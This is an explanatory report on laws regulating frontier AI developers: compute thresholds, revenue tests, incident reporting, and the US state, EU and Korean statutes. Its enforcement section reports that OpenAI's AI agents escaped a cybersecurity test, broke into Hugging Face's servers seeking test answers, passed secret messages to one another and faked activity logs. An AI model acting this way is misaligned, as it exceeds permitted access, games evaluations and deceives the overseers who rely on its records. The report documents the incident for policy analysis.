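# Statutory Regulation of Frontier AI Developers: Scope, Triggers and Consultation

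## What is a frontier AI developer, and why might the law single one out?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models near the limit of what the technology can currently do. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number in the United States at five to ten. Since 2024, legislators in the European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois have placed legal duties on such companies because of the models they build, regardless of how their customers use them. Most law that touches AI instead regulates a particular activity, such as lending or hiring, and applies to anyone who does it. The American frontier statutes address rarer harms, which Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal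 Definition Should Too*, sums up as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

### How developers make and release a model

A general-purpose model begins as a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", which at first encode nothing useful. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text and computer code through the model, and software repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Abilities such as translating Farsi or debugging a program emerge from this training, sometimes abruptly, without anyone programming them in, and developers cannot list in advance everything a new model will be able to do.

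Post-training follows. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and further training strengthens whatever scored well. At this stage a model learns to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and, since 2024, reason at length before answering. Post-training once took about 1 percent of the computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported that by mid-2025 industry observers put it at 10 to 20 percent, and that many expected the share to grow.

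The developer can then offer the model through its own chatbot, let other companies' software send requests to it through an interface, or publish the weights so that anyone may run and change the model (an open-weight release). Banks, schools and software firms build products with the model. They may fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or connect it to tools such as a search engine, so its abilities keep changing after release. Users of early language models also discovered that they could improve the answers by telling the model to think step by step.

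Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. (FLOP per second measures a machine's speed instead.) American laws repeatedly use the figure of 10^26 FLOP, which would take a computer doing a billion operations a second about three billion years. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) calculate in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that the compute behind the most capable models grew 786 million-fold between 2010 and May 2024. Legislators like the measure because it has tended to rise with capability and because developers know it roughly before training starts.

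The definition of a *frontier* model is less settled. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the early statement of the case for these laws, defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper uses "could" so that some duties begin before anyone knows whether the danger is real. It excludes narrow systems, such as a program built to find toxic molecules, on the ground that their makers can foresee the harm and more targeted rules can deal with it. The British government defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day, without reference to danger. Some of Anderljung's co-authors also preferred this kind of definition,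 because the regulator doesn't have to judge a model dangerous before knowing whether the law applies to it.

### Promises, institutes and statutes

AI companies made voluntary safety commitments before legislators made rules. A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the first ones. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay below them, and establish what they would do if a model exceeded them. A company that breaks these commitments may suffer embarrassment, but the commitments themselves carry no legal penalty.

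Governments meanwhile set up safety institutes, public bodies that test and study advanced models. Britain founded the first, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AISI has won respect for its technical work, but it cannot compel a company to hand over a model or act on a warning.

A statute is a law passed by the legislature, and it can compel compliance. Only the legislature can amend it, which is often slow, so statutes commonly let ministers or agencies fill in details through secondary legislation, which they can revise more quickly.

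Any such law sets out whom it covers (its scope), what they must do (their duties) and what causes each duty to apply (its trigger). Suppose a statute requires every company that has trained a model above some quantity of compute to report serious safety incidents within fifteen days. The scope is the companies above the compute threshold, the trigger is an incident, and the duty is to report it. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives other examples of duties a frontier law could contain, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and putting security measures in place. People who argue about "regulating frontier AI" are often arguing about only one of these elements. Someone can object to a heavy duty, for example, without objecting to the scope.

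### The case for regulating the developer

Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, thought that rules written for hospitals, banks or power stations would be valuable but would leave some of the largest risks unaddressed because of how the models work. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, during development or after release, and nobody can test for every task a general model might perform. Safeguards are unreliable because users keep finding prompts that get around a model's refusals. Models can also spread beyond their intended users. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

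Serious harm may arise before there is any product for a sector regulator to inspect. Thieves can copy a model from the developer's servers before its launch. The developer can also use the model internally, for research or to trade on financial markets, and never sell it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add the case of a model that learns to deceive during training. Its users may be the ones deceived, and they have little hope of detecting the trait.

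The law might also single out developers because they can fix faults that their customers cannot, by changing the training data or training the model to refuse a class of requests. Oliver Ritchie (2026), in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, an essay addressed to the British Labour party, argues that regulating developers would also reduce paperwork. If the state wants models to resist "jailbreaking" (prompts that defeat the safeguards), it can make one request of the few companies with the expertise, or thousands of requests of intermediaries without it. He compares this to road law, which has rules about seatbelts as well as rules for drivers. A related worry is that if thousands of applications run on a handful of models, one flaw reaches all of them together. Ritchie and colleagues compare this, more speculatively, to the position of the largest banks.

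The scheme is practicable because there are few developers, but that could change. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that if it became possible to build frontier models with resources that millions of people have, regulators might have to turn to regulating how models are used and defending against misuse.

At least for cyberattack, the argument no longer rests on a forecast, as it did when they wrote. In 2023 they said that deployed models did not yet appear to have the capabilities they feared, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with academic and industry contributors, still rated the cyber and biological risks of current systems as limited. By 2026 Ritchie could cite Anthropic's Mythos model, which had found thousands of previously unknown security vulnerabilities. Anthropic itself decided who should have access to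 the model.

### The case for regulating uses

*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) argues against singling out developers, because existing law already applies to harmful uses of AI. Fraud, civil rights violations and unfair trade practices are illegal whether or not the offender used AI. Similarly, the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer but has no special regime for hammer-making. Legislators also held websites and users accountable rather than regulating the internet's underlying protocols. On this view, consumers need prosecutors with better technical training and agencies that share information, and rules about the mathematics of training models would not help them. Perault writes for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with money in start-ups that such rules might burden, but his argument is still right for a large class of harms.

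Three British regulators said something similar about their own position to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is taking evidence on AI. According to Computer Weekly, they said they have enough statutory powers but lack capacity and resources. But they also explained that those powers cover only the use and deployment of AI, and that none of them can approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. Their testimony supports giving existing regulators more money, but it also confirms the gap that advocates of frontier law want to fill.

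The next serious objection is that a model's safety depends on the context in which it is used. A model that writes persuasively can serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign, and nothing in its weights distinguishes the two uses. An article in Fortune (2026) applies this objection to pre-release tests, arguing that adequate tests would have to anticipate every harmful task and setting, as well as tools not yet invented. The Tony Blair Institute paper also denies that safety is an isolated property of a model, and says sector regulators are best placed to understand what AI does in their own fields.

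This is a strong argument against a law that certifies a model only once, but a much weaker one against regulating developers. The alternative proposed in Fortune is continuous evaluation in the real world, and a developer that runs its model on its own servers is well placed to take part in that. Anderljung and colleagues had themselves proposed repeating risk assessments after release, perhaps every three months.

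The remaining objections concern how early rules affect an industry. Perault argues that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance while a start-up cannot, so the rules protect the firms they are supposed to restrain. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2024), says that if the makers of general-purpose tools are liable for them, only big businesses will be able to make such tools. Early rules may also lock a mistaken idea into law. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that identified dangerous models chiefly by the compute used to train them. The governor vetoed it that September, the same month OpenAI released o1, a model that owed much of its improvement to reinforcement learning and to extra computation when answering.

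Defenders of frontier law reply that a high threshold exempts start-ups, and that putting technical details in secondary legislation keeps mistakes correctable. But a fixed threshold catches smaller and smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. A regulator with wide discretion can also extend its own reach, or come to share the industry's views because the industry employs most of the experts. Anderljung and colleagues, who wanted such rules, listed nearly all of these dangers, including ossification and the entrenchment of incumbents, as reasons to design them carefully.

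Koonin, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, goes further and argues that governments can regulate uses but not development, because the research is public, the computing power is for sale and no single jurisdiction can limit what capabilities exist in the world. That is a good argument against expecting one country to stop a technology, but a weaker one against more modest aims, such as making companies that sell models in a country disclose the models' risks and protect their weights.

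Regulating uses is not always the lighter option, because the burden depends on which version a legislature adopts. Texas legislators considered a bill in 2025, HB 1709, that would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect someone's access to jobs, credit or other services. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, an employer who posted a vacancy on social media might have needed one, since an algorithm decides who sees the post. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has claimed that use-based regulation eventually leads to checking everyone's use of everything, but *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* quotes this and rejects it as a serious misunderstanding. Perault again has a good answer, since he mostly wants governments to enforce existing laws, which requires no impact assessments.

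Specifying the harm resolves much of this disagreement. Punishing the user works when the user is identifiable, within reach of the courts, and able to do only limited damage before being caught. Fraud and discrimination often fit that description. A hostile state using a stolen model does not, and neither does a failure inside the developer's own laboratory, where there is no outside user to punish. Medicine and aviation combine both kinds of rule, as Ritchie and colleagues note. Manufacturers must show that their products are safe, and doctors and pilots must use them competently. Maldonado would confine frontier law to exceptional risks and leave discrimination and surveillance to laws about use. That division seems right, but the two sides still disagree about how likely the exceptional risks are and how much cost they justify.

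### Three choices in every frontier law

A legislature that regulates AI developers has to define which ones the law covers. Anderljung and colleagues wanted a definition that a company could apply before training a model, and that would cover only models there is good reason to think are dangerous. They admitted that none of the definitions they had considered seemed fully satisfying.

A statute also has to specify what triggers its duties. The trigger may be an amount of compute, a level of revenue or spending, a demonstrated capability, an official's decision or an accident, and different duties can have different triggers.

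It must also specify who may change either of these later. The European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold itself, whereas California's statute, according to Maldonado, requires only an annual reassessment. The Tony Blair Institute paper recommended leaving thresholds out of primary legislation so that ministers and regulators could keep up with the technology. But officials who can change a threshold quickly could do so for bad reasons, and Anderljung and colleagues identified abuse of government power as a risk of their own proposal.

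## Which developers and models do existing laws cover?

Three of the five frontier laws now enacted are American state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came into force in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The other two laws, from the European Union and South Korea, cover AI much more broadly, and only a few of their articles deal with the most capable models.

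The state laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a core regulatory template. Their definitions match almost word for word, so most of what follows about California also applies to New York and Illinois.

### The American definitions

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text, defines a foundation model in the usual way but adds the condition that its makers designed it for general-purpose output. Such a model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations. The developer must count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification it makes. A company that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later spends another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, although neither stage passes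 the threshold alone.

A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. California and New York count the computing power the person "intends to use", so a company planning a large enough training run is covered from the day the run begins. Illinois omits those words but still includes anyone who starts the training.

All three states then apply a size test. A *large* frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. Revenue from any source counts, so a small laboratory owned by a large supermarket chain would be a large frontier developer, while an independent laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but few customers would not. Because the test uses the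 previous calendar year's revenue, a company that passes $500 million in March takes on the heavier duties only in the following January.

### Light duties and heavy ones

A developer that passes 10^26 operations takes on the light duties. It must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must give the developer's website and a way to contact it, as well as the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Most companies would put nearly all of this on a product page anyway. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois forbid every frontier developer to retaliate against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a breach of the law.

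Companies with revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The company's transparency report must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

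These duties leave developers to set their own safety standards. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A company can comply easily by adopting an undemanding framework, but it can be fined if it promises more and falls short.

The penalties in the California, New York and Illinois laws apply only to large frontier developers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident therefore breaks the law but faces no fine under it. California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any unlawful business practice, might provide a remedy.

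California's legislature chose this leniency deliberately. It stated in its findings that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

### Catastrophes and reportable incidents

The state laws concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't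 count as damage. The laws also exclude risks from information already publicly accessible in a similar form, and from lawful activity by the federal government.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident", a narrower term than it sounds. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a loss of control, or unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, but only if someone is killed or injured as a result. On this wording, a developer would not have to report the theft of a complete set of weights to the state until someone was hurt.

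The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as it does so in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, starting when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't extend the deadline by investigating slowly. In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

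### What New York and Illinois added

California has no register of the companies its law covers, and SB 53 does not require companies to declare themselves frontier developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in its amended form, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. Privately held companies must name everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more. Developers must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. A new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will publish a list of the companies that have filed. A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day on top of any other penalty.

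New York also gave this office power to make rules, including rules that require more reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports there, has no comparable power. The only regulations SB 53 mentions for it are those recognising federal incident-reporting rules as an adequate substitute. Changing who is covered in California takes a new law. The state's Department of Technology reassesses the definitions each year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply to it, and whether outsiders could verify the answer.

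The New York and California laws also differ in smaller ways. New York requires a framework that describes "in detail" how a company handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how the company approaches it. New York exempts academic research by its accredited universities and limits the law to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Its statute has no whistleblower provisions.

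The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* combines New York's registration scheme with California's whistleblower protections and adds an annual independent audit. From January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its transparency and framework duties. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

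An independent auditor will check whether the developer follows its own framework, but does not have to decide whether the framework is any good. Illinois also delays the duty to have a framework until January 2028, so until then that duty will come mainly from California and New York law.

### The European and Korean laws

The EU AI Act starts with a wider category, general-purpose models, which display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Article 53 requires companies that place such models on the EU market to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the American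 threshold, as a rough sign that a model belongs in this category.

The EU AI Act's nearest equivalent of an American frontier model is a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that level. The provider must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model against attack and report serious incidents. These duties apply regardless of revenue, so a start-up whose model crosses the threshold has the same basic duties as Google.

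Europe also defines harm much more broadly. Systemic risk includes large-scale negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of casualties. The Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show compliance, sets deadlines for the first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

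The European duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine companies for breaking them began a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California.

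South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is mainly about promoting the industry, labelling AI-generated content and governing "high-impact" uses such as medicine and lending. Its frontier provision, Article 32, covers AI systems whose training compute passes 10^26 operations, a level set by presidential decree. The decree also adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is. Companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI system's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

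The maximum fine in Korea is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. If a company breaches the safety duty, the ministry must first order it to correct the breach, and can fine it only if it disobeys. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. Korea tests company size only to decide whether a foreign company must appoint a local representative. The requirement applies to foreign companies with more than 1 trillion won in total revenue, 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or a million daily Korean users.

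| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026; at least a year's grace on fines |
| **Model** | Foundation model above 10^26 operations | As California | As California | General-purpose model; systemic risk presumed above 10^25 | AI system from 10^26 that meets further conditions |
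| **Company test for heavier duties** | Group revenue above $500 million | As California | As California | None | None |
| **Harm** | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | As California | As California | Large-scale effects on health, safety, security, rights or society | Safety risks over the system's life |
| **Lighter duties** | Basic transparency report, incident reports, no misleading statements, whistleblower protection | As California, without whistleblower protection | As California | Documentation, information for businesses using the model, copyright policy, training summary | No lighter tier based on compute |
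| **Heavier duties** | Safety framework, published risk assessments, summaries on internal use | As California, plus registration | As California, plus registration and annual audit | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Risk management, incident monitoring, results sent to the ministry |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | None fixed in the Act |
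| **Enforcer** | Attorney general; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Attorney general; office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general; state emergency management agency | European Commission | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only | As New York | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won |

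### How the American numbers moved

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it would have required companies to determine whether their products could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, undergo annual outside audits and maintain a "kill switch".

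In 2025 Senator Scott Wiener returned with SB 53, at first a more modest bill. His July press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, announced amendments that turned it into a disclosure law for the largest companies, following the advice of experts whom Newsom had convened. A version from that summer set the revenue threshold at $100 million. The California Legislature's bill analysis records further Assembly amendments on 5 September, which gave the Act its present name. By the time Newsom signed it on 29 September, the threshold was $500 million, so a frontier developer with revenue of $200 million has to publish a short description of its model but does not need a safety framework. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill.

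New York's figures changed more. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It defined a large developer as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models, with no revenue test. It also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. In distillation, a developer trains a new and usually smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can pass on much of the stronger model's ability at far lower cost.

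Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amending bill, S8828, became law in March 2026 and replaced the whole article with a version of California's law. The new definition drops all reference to distillation, so a distilled model appears to be covered only if its own training passes 10^26 operations.

Switching the threshold from spending to revenue also changed which companies have the heavier duties. A laboratory that spends $1 billion on training before it has anything to sell would have been a large developer under the original RAISE Act, but falls into the lower tier under the amended one. This is a loss, because such a laboratory could well be at the frontier and can clearly afford to write a safety framework.

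The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, leaving a limit of $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. They removed a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No state law now contains such a ban, although a company that released a model in breach of its own framework could be fined.

### The first year of enforcement

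In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little human direction) had escaped from one of its internal tests and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The roughly 700 agents involved were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had set them.

The attack was close to what SB 53 was meant to address, but it didn't trigger the law. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Mission Local reported. His office later added that the law wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

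The clause on deception is harder to dismiss. A report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. They did so during a test of hacking ability, and SB 53 exempts deception only in tests designed to provoke it. Snow could still be right if the agents' conduct didn't show "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the law doesn't define. But he answered more than two weeks before METR published its findings, and SB 53 gives his office no power to demand a company's records.

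The reporting system produced no information in this case, and most of what the public learned came from OpenAI itself or from investigators it chose to admit. Those investigators could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

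The published documents have also drawn complaints. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of promising to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, and not doing so for its new models. If that promise is part of OpenAI's framework, breaking it could bring a penalty under SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, had already said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

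California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight and in a flawed environment. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27 to the public. A company spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

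The older laws give the state more remedies than SB 53 does. Bonta is asking for only $2,500 per violation from each defendant, but he also wants court orders to change how OpenAI works and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. SB 53 itself lets him seek only a fine.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI, whose leaders opposed that bill, now wants California to strengthen SB 53. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, an order that CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. One argument for having started with disclosure is that it suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules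 can, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws.

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably go unreported there too, regardless of the 72-hour deadline. New York is better placed to respond because its new office can require additional reports without new legislation. Europe's code has a category for cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day reporting deadline, that fits the attack more closely than anything in the state laws. But the European duties mainly concern models on the market, and the models in OpenAI's test were experimental.

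## How does a training-compute threshold work, and where does it fail?

All five laws use training compute to identify the most capable models, with a threshold of 10^25 operations in Europe and 10^26 elsewhere. Developers cannot measure this compute directly, so they have to estimate it from the model's design or from the hardware used to train it.

### Estimating the compute

For most large language models, the formula for estimating training compute (C) from a model's design is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, counting repeats. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the same formula with P in place of N.

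The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. The model first makes a prediction (the forward pass), which takes two operations per parameter, one to multiply a number by the parameter and one to add the result to a running total. The software then works back from the error to find how each parameter should change (the backward pass). This takes about four more operations, because the software has to trace the error both to the parameters and to the intermediate values passed between the model's layers.

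Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists the same figure for Llama 3.1 405B. That figure is nearly four times the European threshold but less than 40% of the American one, so European law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, while California doesn't count it as a frontier model.

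The formula assumes a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token, but many newer models use only a fraction of them for each token. Suppose a developer trains a model with 600 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token, on 15 trillion tokens. Entering all the parameters gives 5.4 × 10^25 operations, while entering only the active ones gives 3.6 × 10^24, which is much closer to the actual total and below both thresholds.

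The hardware method multiplies the number of chips the developer used, the number of seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that peak the chips actually achieved (their utilisation). For 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running for 70 days at 40 percent utilisation, the result is again about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Clusters have since grown. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, describes 100,000 chips as the working unit of frontier compute in 2026. A cluster of that many of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, each with a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, would pass the European threshold in 31 hours and the American one in 13 days at 40 percent utilisation.

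Utilisation is the easiest of the four numbers to get wrong. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a pair of language models, applies the Commission's hardware formula to each stage of training. The larger model used about 4.6 × 10^23 operations. Utilisation reached 85 percent in one stage and 56 percent in another, and assuming 30 percent throughout would have cut the calculated total by more than half. Both models are far below the 10^25 threshold. But a company whose true total was 2 × 10^25 could make the same assumption, calculate 9 × 10^24, and conclude that Europe's heavier duties didn't apply to it.

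The European Commission accepts any estimation method as long as the result is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent, and it expects the provider to write down its assumptions. This tolerance is reasonable for an estimate made before training ends, but it means that some models cannot be clearly placed above or below the 10^25 threshold. For example, an estimate of 9 × 10^24 is compatible with a true figure of nearly 1.2 × 10^25.

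### What goes into the total

Developers also have to decide which computation to count. The Commission's general rule for the systemic-risk threshold is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The computation a developer uses to generate synthetic data (training material written by another model) also counts toward the threshold, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. It can leave out computation spent on failed data-generation experiments whose results it discards, safety testing, research that only taught its staff something, and separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

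An abandoned training run doesn't count towards a later model that starts afresh, but if the developer reuses the run's weights, the computation used to produce them does count. The American statutes don't mention synthetic data. Even an abandoned run can trigger coverage under them, because coverage begins when a developer starts a large enough run.

These rules can determine whether a law applies. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, using 8.4 × 10^24 operations, and spends another 1.2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. The total is 9.6 × 10^24, just under the European threshold. Suppose also that some of the training data came from an in-house model with 400 billion parameters, which generated a trillion tokens, and that the developer kept a tenth of them. Generating text requires only the forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter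 per token, so producing the trillion tokens took 8 × 10^23 operations.

| Counting rule | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 8.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |
| The same, plus the synthetic data the developer kept | 9.7 × 10^24 | No |
| The same, plus all the synthetic data it generated (the Commission's rule) | 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes |
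| The Commission's rule, if the developer publishes the data | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |

The model is the same in every row. Publishing the data may help other researchers, but it doesn't make the model safer.

Under the Commission's most generous exclusion, a developer that distils a model need not count the computation used to train the larger parent model. A company could use 4 × 10^26 operations to train a large model, then distil much of its ability into a small one using 5 × 10^24, and the small model would fall below every threshold now in law. But counting the parent's training would also be absurd, since a tiny model that learned a single task from a very large one would have the same legal status as its parent. New York's original RAISE Act avoided this problem by applying a separate cost test to distilled models.

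### Why legislators chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of the measure. More training compute lowers a model's prediction error along fairly regular curves, known as scaling laws, and lower error tends to bring greater capabilities. More capable models are more useful to people who want to misuse them, and people rely on them more heavily, so their failures do more damage. Heim and Koessler concede that each of these relationships is imperfect and call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

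Supporters of a training-compute threshold prefer it mainly for practical reasons. A developer can calculate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test, so duties such as protecting the weights from theft can start with the training run. A company that rents out computing power can confirm roughly how much a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs. A developer can tune a model to score badly on a particular test, but it can't easily cut the compute without making the model worse.

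Training with more compute also costs more money. Heim and Koessler estimate, using 2024 rental prices they admit were optimistic, that a final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and experiments. A high threshold therefore exempts university laboratories and most start-ups without anyone having to define a start-up.
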